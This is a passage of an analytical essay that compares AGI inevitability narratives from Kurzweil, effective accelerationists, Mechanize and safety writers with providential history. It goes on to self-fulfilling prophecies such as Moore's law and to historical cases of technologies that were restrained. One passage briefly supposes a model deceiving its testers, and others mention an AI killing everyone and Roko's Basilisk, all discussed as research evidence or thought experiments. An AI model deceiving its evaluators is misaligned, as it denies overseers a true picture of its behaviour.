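Ray Kurzweil gives history a purpose, as providential history does, but without God. Fisher and Severini report that he calls the spread of order since the Big Bang the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity our "destiny". He expects intelligence to spread from Earth and rearrange the universe's matter and energy for the best possible computation. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet".

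If God arrives only at the end of history, nobody was there at the beginning to plan it. Teilhard avoided this difficulty by holding that the centre towards which history converges already exists. Kurzweil describes a purpose that belongs to no one. If by "purpose" he means only the direction in which things have been going, he is describing a trend and needs another reason to think it must continue.

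### Effective accelerationism

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism began with a tweet in May 2022 from a user calling himself Beff Jezos. That July, he and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, set out its principles. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter rearranges itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and release it as heat. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter does more of this. In their view, life does it well, intelligent life does it better, and companies and states are larger organisms that compete to do it better still. Because markets direct resources to the most useful of these organisms, they argue, capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and the process tends towards a limit called the technocapital singularity.

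Even if England is right, that doesn't make AGI inevitable. A wildfire releases stored energy much faster than the animals in the forest do, though it isn't intelligent. A treaty against superintelligence wouldn't break any law of thermodynamics either, because the world would still turn energy into heat in other ways.

Another assumption in the notes is that people ought to help with whatever the universe favours. A reader replied below beff's post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem.

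beff uses a theorem from evolutionary biology against regulation. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. For example, suppose that half of an economy's companies grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 10 per cent. Average growth starts at 6 per cent and then rises, because the faster companies make up more and more of the economy. If all of them grew at 6 per cent, the average would stay where it was. Regulators who make companies more alike therefore slow progress down.

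But the theorem is about growth, and it applies to a profitable fraud as much as to a useful drug. Variety also helps only while those who fail don't seriously harm the others, and a company that lost control of a superintelligence might destroy its competitors as well as itself.

Accelerationists are inconsistent about whether anyone could stop the process. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes their manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But beff also argues that humans would never have evolved if every species had feared being replaced by its descendants, which implies that fear can stop the process. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the investor Marc Andreessen expects an "upward spiral" from the "techno-capital machine" provided that nobody constrains it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism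 With A Smile* quotes the slogan "accelerate or die", which implies that people could choose not to accelerate.

The notes are more confident about the result. beff tells readers not to worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will take over, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. The notes give no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness would help a machine compete. The claim serves the same purpose as God's goodness in older histories, because it assures people that whichever intelligence prevails will deserve to. The notes also express no special loyalty to biological life and compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth, so the replacement of humanity could count as a success.

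Moynihan compares this attitude with that of the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by abandoning moral restraint. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, had already warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". So Christians disagreed long ago about whether to hurry towards the end of history.

### Mechanize

Barnett and colleagues find no purpose in the universe, but they argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They predict great abundance and cures that lengthen billions of lives. They also suggest that people might be able to end chronic pain, adjust their own emotions precisely, and feel joys far greater than today's best experiences. They write that little can stop progress towards this future, and that "We should be glad." They end the essay by asking who wants to "help accelerate the inevitable"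 and saying that their company is hiring software engineers.

Something can be inevitable without being desirable. If full automation were certain and bad, it would be sensible to delay it as long as possible. So the case for joining Mechanize depends on automation being good, and automation's inevitability adds only that staying away won't prevent it.

Barnett has sounded less glad in the past. Drago quotes his earlier estimate of a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within a century. This doesn't contradict the essay, because people could live on investments, charity or government payments. Mechanize points out that governments already redistribute a great deal of income, although the rich would presumably prefer that they didn't.

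Drago shares Borretti's worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. He argues that most governments that live on oil money treat their people badly, and that Mechanize's example, Qatar, is an exception.

Barnett also admitted that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution, and that AGI might then leave them worse off. Bossuet could never have admitted that God's plan might do more harm than good. Mechanize is weighing benefits against harms, though the essay hardly mentions the harms, and anyone with better figures can dispute its conclusion.

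### Safety writers who take arrival as given

Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025) finds prophecy on both sides of the argument over AI. It interprets effective altruists as telling a story of good and evil in which AI brings utopia if it is aligned with human values and annihilation if it is not. Citation Needed describes effective altruists as wanting to develop AI slowly, so that an "inevitable superintelligence" benefits people. This description fits Amodei quite well, but not MIRI.

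Even the writers who fit the comparison with providence do not claim that anyone directs history. Mustafa Suleyman comes closest when he writes as though technology had a fate of its own, but Fisher and Severini note that he also explains its growth by demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives.

In AGI narratives, as in providential history, people bring about results they never intended, but in AGI narratives the results may be terrible. Kant thought that selfish rulers would push one another towards peace, whereas AI safety writers fear that well-meaning companies will drive each other into a disaster that none of them wants.

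People who tell AGI narratives don't usually read events as signs of a purpose. If a model deceives its testers, they treat the deception as evidence of what similar models will do, and other researchers can repeat the test. In their accounts, if AI kills everyone, no later good makes up for it.

| Part of providence | Teilhard | Kurzweil | Effective accelerationism | Mechanize | Safety writers who expect AGI regardless |
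|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone directs history | Yes, God | No, though history has a purpose | The "will of the universe", perhaps a metaphor | No | No |
| Nobody can change the end | Unification is certain, its success only to faith | Yes | Yes, but regulators might | Full automation is certain | AGI's arrival is certain, its outcome open |
| People serve it unknowingly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through markets | Yes, through incentives | Yes, perhaps to their ruin |
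| Events reveal a purpose | Yes | Yes, in exponential trends | Yes, in evolution and markets | No | No |
| The final good justifies the evil | Yes | Partly, since he expects the benefits to outweigh the dangers | Yes, perhaps even humanity's replacement | It probably outweighs the costs | Not if people die out |

Every column has an outcome that people can't avoid and that they bring about for reasons of their own. These two features alone are weak evidence of providential thinking. A traffic engineer may predict that a new motorway will fill up whatever the council says, and that drivers will cause the jam by trying to save time. Teilhard, Kurzweil and the accelerationists also think that the process has a purpose and that the purpose is good.

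### Technocalvinism

Drago published his reply to Mechanize's essay on 28 October 2025, three weeks after the essay appeared. He uses "technocalvinism" to mean the belief that nobody can change how technology develops, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He takes the name from Calvin's doctrine of double predestination, which holds that God chose in advance both who is saved and who is damned.

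The comparison with Calvin is weak in two respects. Calvin's God decides the fate of each person, whereas AGI narratives present one event as inevitable and usually have humanity saved or lost together. Most of them also leave salvation partly open, which is closer to the view of the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius, who argued against Calvin's followers that people can refuse God's offer of salvation. Effective accelerationism is the closest to Calvin, because its supporters expect evolution to select some kinds of mind and discard others regardless of what they deserve.

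Calvin also held that the damned were guilty of their own sins, even though God had decreed their damnation. Barnett and colleagues claim to be doing good, not to be blameless, so they need an excuse only if they are wrong about that good. Drago thinks "the incentives made me do it" would then be no better a defence than following orders. If their work made no difference, they also couldn't take credit for the cures.

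Drago adds that people who deny human agency tend to act as if they had it. Marx thought revolution was a law of history, yet wrote a pamphlet to start one. Calvin thought God had already chosen the saved, yet kept preaching. "He behaved like he was wrong", Drago says, and anyone who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to act on it.

People can consistently believe that an outcome is fixed and still work to bring it about. Calvin believed that God brings the chosen to faith through preaching, so a sermon could help carry out God's decree. Chrysippus had argued similarly that a patient may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten and ease the birth pangs.

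Barnett and colleagues can give a similar reply, since they say that people can delay or hasten automation. About 60 million people die each year. If automation led to cures that prevented a tenth of these deaths, automating a year sooner would save six million lives. By the same reasoning, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving eight million of the eight billion people now alive. Effort can also change who benefits, because whoever automates a job first may collect most of the profit. Someone can therefore believe that automation is inevitable and still have strong motives, generous or selfish, for hastening it.

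But this reply gives up the idea that nobody is responsible. An engineer who helps automate work five years sooner, before governments have decided how people without wages will live, bears some responsibility for what happens in those five years. Marx's followers also changed more than the timing. They first took power in Russia, where his theory gave less reason to expect a revolution than in Britain or Germany because industry was still young. The worldwide revolution never came. Drago is wrong that campaigning for the inevitable is incoherent, but right that the campaigners can be mistaken about what is inevitable.

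### What separates a forecast from a providence

The most obvious difference is that nobody guarantees AGI will turn out well. Safety writers fear extinction, and Barnett and colleagues say only that the benefits will "likely" exceed the costs. Critics can answer that Tocqueville didn't guarantee democracy would turn out well either, so an uncertain outcome doesn't rule out providence. But he relied on God's will to explain why democracy was inevitable, and the claim that AGI is inevitable needs other support.

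Defenders of AGI inevitability narratives say they can identify what drives the change they predict. *Human agency at stake* objects to a comparison between founders who think total automation is inevitable and a medieval peasant who thinks the same of feudalism. The peasant expects the existing order to last, it argues, while the founders expect it to keep changing in one direction. Their expectation requires a law of history, which the essay looks for in Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx, who saw production as the main driver of historical change. Whether or not these thinkers were right, people can investigate how production changes, as they can investigate the supply of chips or rivalry between states.

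The critics answer that Bossuet also named causes, and thought that God worked through them. The comparison with providence depends on whether a writer would change the forecast if the causes changed. Amodei's reasons include the lack of any way to enforce an agreement with authoritarian states, so effective inspections would remove one of them. Kurzweil expects another technology to take over whenever one levels off, so it is much harder to say what would change his mind.

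Forecasters revise their predictions, but so do prophets. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when that didn't happen, his followers settled on 22 October. After that date also passed, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. Moving the date of AGI is therefore no proof of open-mindedness. Willingness to lower the chance that it happens at all is better evidence. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey left a 20 per cent chance that the AI in question wouldn't exist by 2100, whereas Christian doctrine treats the last judgement as certain.

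The best argument for treating fear of AI separately is Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, and extinction, which ends it. A superintelligence that killed everyone as a side effect of some other goal wouldn't be judging them, and its opponents would die along with its builders.

One well-known exception is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about an all-powerful and otherwise kind superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. It judges individuals by what they did, as God does at the Last Judgement. But few people who worry about AI believe in it, and their usual arguments don't need it.

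Critics can reply that the safety story includes hope for utopia as well as fear of extinction. Opinio Juris is right about this, and Moynihan agrees that old expectations survive in that hope. Some people hope that an aligned AGI would answer every important question and end disagreement, much as Christians once expected a thousand years of happiness on earth. Others want to fill the universe with conscious life, which Moynihan traces to the belief that a good God would have left no part of creation empty. Astronomers have found no conscious life elsewhere, so a full universe, which believers once took for a fact, has become a goal. A person can hold these hopes along with the fear of extinction, but only the hopes resemble providence.

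Even if every part of the AGI story came from Christianity, it could still be true, because an idea's religious origin doesn't determine whether it is right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The idea sounded like Genesis, which was one reason the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted it. In the 1960s astronomers detected faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists accepted that something like Lemaître's beginning had happened.

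The resemblance between AGI narratives and providential history doesn't prove that one descends from the other, either. Fisher and Severini mention only a "possible" historical link between Teilhard and the movement that formed around the Singularity. Some critics match Kurzweil's six epochs, two at a time, with the three ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit described by the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, but this is weak evidence of descent because almost any list of six can be divided into three pairs.

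Moynihan's comparison with William of Ockham is more interesting, because medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what he had chosen to do, which resembles the modern distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. AI researchers may have inherited the idea. Or perhaps anyone who thinks hard about an agent that nobody can restrain will ask what it might do and what would make it behave. In that case, researchers could have reached the distinction independently, as Hall and Héroult each discovered the same way to smelt aluminium.

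The critics' best answer is that origins matter when people offer belief itself as evidence. A belief supports a claim only if people would be less likely to hold it were the claim false:

odds after = odds before × P(belief, if true) / P(belief, if false)

Suppose you think there is an even chance that AGI is near, and then learn that a researcher expects it soon. If researchers would expect it with a probability of 0.9 when it was near and only 0.1 when it wasn't, the odds that it is near become nine to one, or 90 per cent. But if a culture steeped in apocalypse would lead them to expect some great threshold anyway, raising the second figure to 0.6, the odds are only 1.5 to one, or 60 per cent. This is a good reason to give surveys and confident essays less weight, but not to doubt a machine-checked proof by an AI system, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone in the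 laboratory grew up believing.

Doubts that AGI is possible should be discounted in the same way. Europeans believed for centuries that God had given only human beings a rational soul, and someone raised in that tradition might well expect machines to fall short of human reasoning whatever the evidence.

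## How believing in inevitability can help bring the event about

A belief about the future can help cause what it predicts. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, and the same may be true of his belief that nobody can stop the technology. Investors who are sure that AGI is coming have a reason to fund it, researchers go where the money is, and governments hesitate to restrain an industry they think their country's future depends on. Rivals hurry to keep up, while people with other ideas about AI struggle to find funding. These effects make AGI more likely, which makes those who predicted it look right.

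### A sound bank that fails

Merton (1948), the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, also named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his hypothetical example, a rumour spreads one Wednesday in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the longer the queue grows, the more reason others have to join it. By the end of Thursday, the bank has failed.

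Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. In one of his examples, the leaders of two countries think that war between them is "inevitable". Each country sees the other's precautions as threats and arms itself in response, until the expectation of war helps cause one. Astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit.

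Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a test for whether a belief helped to cause the outcome it predicted. It did if changing the belief and nothing else would have changed the outcome. Otherwise, the believers had simply noticed something true. Biggs adds that for a prophecy to be self-fulfilling, at least some of the people involved must fail to see their own part in the result. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so the practice is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

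A company that spends billions on AGI because it expects others to build it anyway gives those others a reason to expect the same of it. Investors know that nobody will build AGI without money, so they partly understand their role in bringing it about, but they may miss that their rivals are reasoning the same way.

It is hard to prove that a prediction helped cause an event, because a prediction that was simply accurate looks much the same. Some banks that people expect to fail are already insolvent. Researchers can sometimes separate the two cases by experiment, and Biggs describes one that found people were more likely to download a song if they believed other users liked it. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on investors' beliefs about AGI worldwide, so the evidence about AGI will be less direct.

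### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. When somebody promises that a device will be possible, other people take an interest. Engineers and funders work out what it would need, set targets and measure progress against them. Developing the device was at first only an option, but missing a target date now counts as a failure. Good results bring in more support, while bad ones may lead people to revise the promise or give it up. One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

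Nerlich (2017) explains that people who describe a future in a certain way lead others to act, for example by investing, and those actions bring that future closer. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, pointed out that promises matter especially before a technology reaches the market, when it needs investment but hasn't yet been shown to be useful. The study of such promises was a named field by the time Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology appear "as a necessity".

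Expectations can explain why people fund a technology, but they can't make it work. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the programme's supporters hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would dominate AI, much as people now fear that China will. The programme failed even by its own standards.

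### Moore's law

The best-known example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in technology comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew a five-point graph showing that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He saw no reason why this shouldn't continue for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components by 1975, and he was about right. Mollick (2006) explains that the prediction could then confirm itself because companies used Moore's law to set their production goals, and when they met the goals, the law looked more reliable.

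Companies needed a shared prediction because making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one affects the steps before and after it. Different firms supply the tools and materials, and they have to plan years ahead without fully knowing one another's plans. A supplier wastes money if it is ready two years early and delays everyone else if it is two years late. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody argues that Moore's law gave them all a shared target. Even chief executives felt bound by it, because they believed their suppliers and competitors were too.

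Intel was partly responsible for this. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law because Intel depended on other companies' equipment and materials. They also set up the national and international roadmaps that fixed the industry's direction and pace. *National technology roadmaps* describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on the American roadmaps, which covered the next 15 years.

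It is harder to say how much of the progress the belief caused. Kevin Kelly thinks the trend was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* argues similarly, noting that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also improved exponentially. It suggests that Soviet engineers completely cut off from the West would have reduced costs exponentially too. The dates partly support this view. The first national roadmap appeared in 1994, nearly thirty years after Moore's paper, so it can't have caused the earlier doublings, although companies may already have been using the law informally.

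Moore also had to revise his law to fit the technology. In 1975 he said that the doubling of components per chip would slow to once every two years by about 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave little room for further gains from clever design. The new chips failed because background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost immediately. If the industry's belief alone could have fulfilled the prophecy, the number of components would have kept doubling every year.

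But Bits&Chips concedes that the pace might depend on the society. Over 20 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 100. Chips that took 20 years at the faster rate would take 30 at the slower one. So even if cheap computing was bound to come, a shared target could have brought both it and today's AI forward by a decade.

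AI companies have something similar in scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers use more data and computing power. OpenAI published a well-known version in 2020. A company can use these laws to justify building a data centre years before it trains the model that will run there. But while chipmakers could aim for a specific number of components, there is no agreed way to measure AGI, so AI companies share a target for computing power, which they hope will lead to AGI.

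The chip roadmaps also show that fierce competitors can agree on how fast to go. That should encourage anyone who wants AI companies to agree on limits, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. But such an agreement would be harder to keep, because any company that broke it would gain an advantage, while following the roadmaps meant doing roughly what each company already wanted to do.

### What the critics have shown about AGI

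O'Sullivan thinks belief in AGI is self-fulfilling in much this way. In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. People who might have worked on explainable AI, or on AI for social good, end up scaling language models instead.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points to the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in April 2025 to pay for AGI research, a record for a private technology start-up. He also mentions Stargate, a $500 billion computing project that President Trump endorsed. These figures don't show how much of the money depended on belief in AGI. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so an investor who didn't believe in AGI could still have wanted a share in OpenAI.

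The AI Now Institute has some evidence that belief in AGI was stronger than expert opinion justified. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies kept spending as though it would. This doesn't show that the companies were wrong, and AI's progress since then has fit the investors' expectations better than the researchers'.

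Belief in AGI could also keep AI companies' valuations high without producing AGI. Biggs compares bank runs with investment bubbles, using the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a 50 per cent return in 45 days. Ponzi paid early investors with money from later ones, so belief in high returns made them real for a while, until the scheme collapsed. Unlike Ponzi, AI companies spend much of their money on computers and researchers, which can produce better AI even if the valuations later fall.

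O'Sullivan gives no figures for the research that people abandoned, and the boom could either reduce or increase work on alternatives. It may draw people away from explainable AI, but it also gives that field much more to explain, and some companies that build the largest models employ teams to find out how those models work. Showing that alternatives had lost out would require comparing their funding with what they would have received without the boom.

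All three critics also make claims about motive, with much less evidence. O'Sullivan writes that the talk of superintelligence is really about profit. The AI Now Institute says more cautiously that this talk helps sustain investment, which could be true whatever anyone intended. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI's vagueness is deliberate and serves a "cyberlibertarian" programme, which treats democratic regulation as an obstacle to technology and free markets. He infers this from executives' public statements, the sources of their funding and the politics of some investors.

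Executives' profit from a belief is a good reason to check it, but they may still hold it sincerely. Altman told Musk in a private 2015 email that nobody was likely to stop AI. He did not yet have an AI company to promote, though he proposed starting one in the same email.

Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that people can hardly check them. Some predictions of AGI fit this description, but he also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. People will soon be able to compare that forecast with events. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a fiction, partly because he considers it technically infeasible. That claim is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was a year earlier.

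### Whether people come to like what they expect

Belief in inevitability might also weaken opposition. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would give up that responsibility because they would see no point in "fighting the inevitable".

Psychologists have found that people tend to view an outcome more favorably when they expect it. In a survey of 288 people shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost varied how likely a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. In a second study, 203 students reacted similarly to possible changes in their tuition fees, but only when the changes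 were large. People with little at stake didn't adjust their views.

In 2018 Kristin Laurin reported that people's attitudes shift again when a change takes effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it began than in the days before. She found similar shifts among people in Ontario when a smoking ban began and among Americans when Donald Trump became president in 2017.

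If people react to AI in the same way, they will object to AGI less when they hear that it is certain, and less still once they are living with it. But these studies were about candidates, fees and bans, not AI. They also measured what people thought, and someone can think a little better of an outcome and still campaign against it. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling one randomly chosen group that AGI will come whatever governments do, and another that it depends on what governments do. They could then compare how many people in each group signed a petition for a pause or gave money to a campaign for one.

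### Warnings that could defeat themselves

A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. Merton called this kind of prediction a suicidal prophecy. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another route and leave it clear. People who warn about AGI hope to have this effect. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) observes that confident stories about the future give power both to those who want to build that future and to those who want to prevent it.

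In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter calling on companies to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman warned senators about the dangers of AGI that May. Governments then did a good deal, as O'Sullivan's own examples show. President Biden's executive order put its strictest duties on developers of the most capable models, including future models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, and the European Union's AI Act included rules on the risks of general-purpose models.

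O'Sullivan objects that these measures address speculative dangers while warehouse workers suffer under the AI that already exists. He may be right about the priorities. But if the measures do address speculative dangers, then predictions of very powerful AI led governments to impose new duties on the companies making those predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's view that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse for inaction, unless governments have acted on future AI while neglecting present AI.

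The institute also says that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton about his fears, which can't establish such a broad claim. Better evidence is that people who distrusted the companies already in the lead founded OpenAI and then Anthropic.

So far the warnings haven't prevented what they predict. Companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The effect of a warning probably depends on whether people think they can act on it. People who fear AGI have a reason to oppose it quickly if they hear that it is near, but if they also hear that nobody can stop it, they have a reason to prepare for it instead. Campaigners who exaggerate how certain AGI is may therefore get people's attention but discourage them from helping to stop it.

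Confident stories about the future can be useful. boyd cites research on NASA teams that plan space missions as if the missions were sure to happen, which helps people work together when their funding is uncertain. But budgets and politicians restrain NASA's teams, and she sees fewer such checks on AI companies. She would rather ask how a technology changes the chances of different futures than predict a single one.

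### Responsibility for a prophecy

People who build AGI sometimes defend themselves by saying that others would build it anyway. If the belief that AGI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling, this defense is weaker than it seems, because it assumes that the others' actions are fixed when they are partly a reaction to the person making the excuse.

If a famous financier had started the rumour about Merton's bank, he couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that the bank failed as he predicted. The thousandth person in the queue is in a different position, because by then the bank is failing and she couldn't save it by going home. The heads of the largest AI companies are more like the financier, because investors, rivals and governments act on what they say. A junior engineer who joins one of those companies today is more like the woman in the queue. But the engineer needs a better reason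 for joining, because she is helping to build the thing that people fear, while the depositor only wants her savings back.

If the financier believed the rumour, he wasn't lying, but with so many people listening he should have checked it before repeating it. The same applies to people who announce that AGI is unstoppable, including critics and campaigners. *Prophets of Inevitability* points to the lecture fees and book contracts technological prophets can earn, and boyd notes that critics' extreme predictions appeal to funders and make fantastic opinion pieces.

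### Why a self-fulfilling forecast counts against inevitability

A simple model shows how belief and inevitability are related. Let b be how confident investors and governments are that AGI will arrive by 2035, from 0 for complete disbelief to 1 for certainty. Then

P(arrival by 2035) = a + kb

where a is the chance that AGI would arrive if nobody expected it, and k is how much complete confidence would add. For Halley's comet, k is zero. For Merton's bank, a is close to zero and k close to 1. A warning that leads governments to ban AGI makes k negative. Suppose that for AGI a is 0.2 and k is 0.6:

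| How confident people are | Chance that AGI arrives by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

In this invented example, people who are certain that AGI will arrive make it four times as likely as it would be if nobody expected it, but they are still overconfident. The only forecast that would be correct if everyone believed it is 50 per cent.

If AGI were inevitable, it would arrive whatever people believed. Its probability would be close to 1 even if nobody thought it inevitable, so belief could add almost nothing. The more that belief contributes to AGI, the less inevitable AGI is. It is therefore risky to cite the investment boom as proof that nobody can stop AGI, since the boom may exist partly because investors think so.

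A defender could reply that people aren't free to believe whatever they like, and that AI systems can now do so much that investors and governments may never again be less than, say, 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive. In the example, the chance of AGI would then never fall below 68 per cent, or below 90 per cent if a and k were both 0.5. Merton doubted that people give up false beliefs when they hear the truth, and he had little faith in educational campaigns.

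But people can sometimes stop a prophecy from fulfilling itself without changing anyone's mind. In Merton's main example, white trade unionists excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs available, so many did break strikes. In industries where unions later admitted black workers, those workers almost entirely stopped breaking strikes. Governments have also made bank runs rarer by insuring deposits, which gives even people who believe a rumour less reason to join the queue. Deposit insurance lowers k rather than b. An agreement with inspections could do the same for AGI, because a government that still expected AGI would have less need to race for it.

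AGI may also have become harder to stop over time. Merton's bank was sound on Tuesday and could not be saved by the end of Thursday. Similarly, Altman may have been wrong in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, but he may be closer to right now that companies have spent eleven years publishing methods, training engineers and building data centres. All of these would still exist if investors lost confidence tomorrow, so they have raised a. But k is not zero as long as AI's progress depends on new money every year.

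## What the record of slowed and abandoned technologies shows

If AGI will come whatever anyone chooses, we would expect people to have had little success in holding back other very useful technologies. Sam Altman seems to have thought so in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in Obsolete's *human level ai is not inevitable*, a post about his July 2025 article for The Guardian.

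Lovely argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have restrained valuable technologies before. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". His examples can't prove a claim that strong, because AGI may be more tempting than any of them. The best evidence against inevitability would be a case where people gave up something enormously valuable for a long time.

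### Collections of cases

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list. Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, names about ten fields in which she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed valuable work, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and much of medicine. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

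Grace adds that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". But once the Second World War gave governments an urgent reason to want penicillin, companies were mass-producing it within about five years. Governments and investors already want AGI, so it is more like penicillin after 1939 than before, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI.

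Grace also criticises treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever. This is a fair complaint against people who dismiss a treaty because somebody would eventually break it.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, went on to look for stricter examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. The group has investigated three in detail, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough values:

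| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions after accidents and local protests |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

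These are huge sums, but most of the value would have gone to the public. An oil company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, and a vaccine maker couldn't charge for every death it prevented. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. According to the paper, companies will probably find it easier to profit from AI than from geoengineering or nuclear power. If so, the first two cases are weaker evidence about AGI than their dollar values suggest.

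The geoengineering case also shows how fragile a taboo can be. Climate scientists discouraged even small experiments, so opponents could object that nobody had shown the method to be safe. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled the broadest survey of delayed and abandoned technologies, a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases. *Paths Untaken* (2022), published by Verfassungsblog, describes what they have in common. Some cases were accidental, as when English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others were deliberate, such as the decision not to build Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the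 one dropped on Hiroshima.

Maas thinks such lists undercount restraint. People remember weapons that were built better than plans that nobody pursued. When a government gives up a promising technology, later observers also tend to assume it would never have worked.

This is plausible, but he errs the other way in some of his own cases. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, although poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He counts a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but gunsmiths there kept making some guns throughout. He also includes the end of America's Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1980s AI programme that failed by its own standards, so abandoning it took much less restraint than abandoning something that worked.

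Nobody knows how many technologies people have seriously considered, so 160 cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas concludes only that the record of restraint is better than most people expect, and he warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Governments found it easier to drop projects that a single institution controlled, or that took many years and earned nothing before they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

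### Five cases

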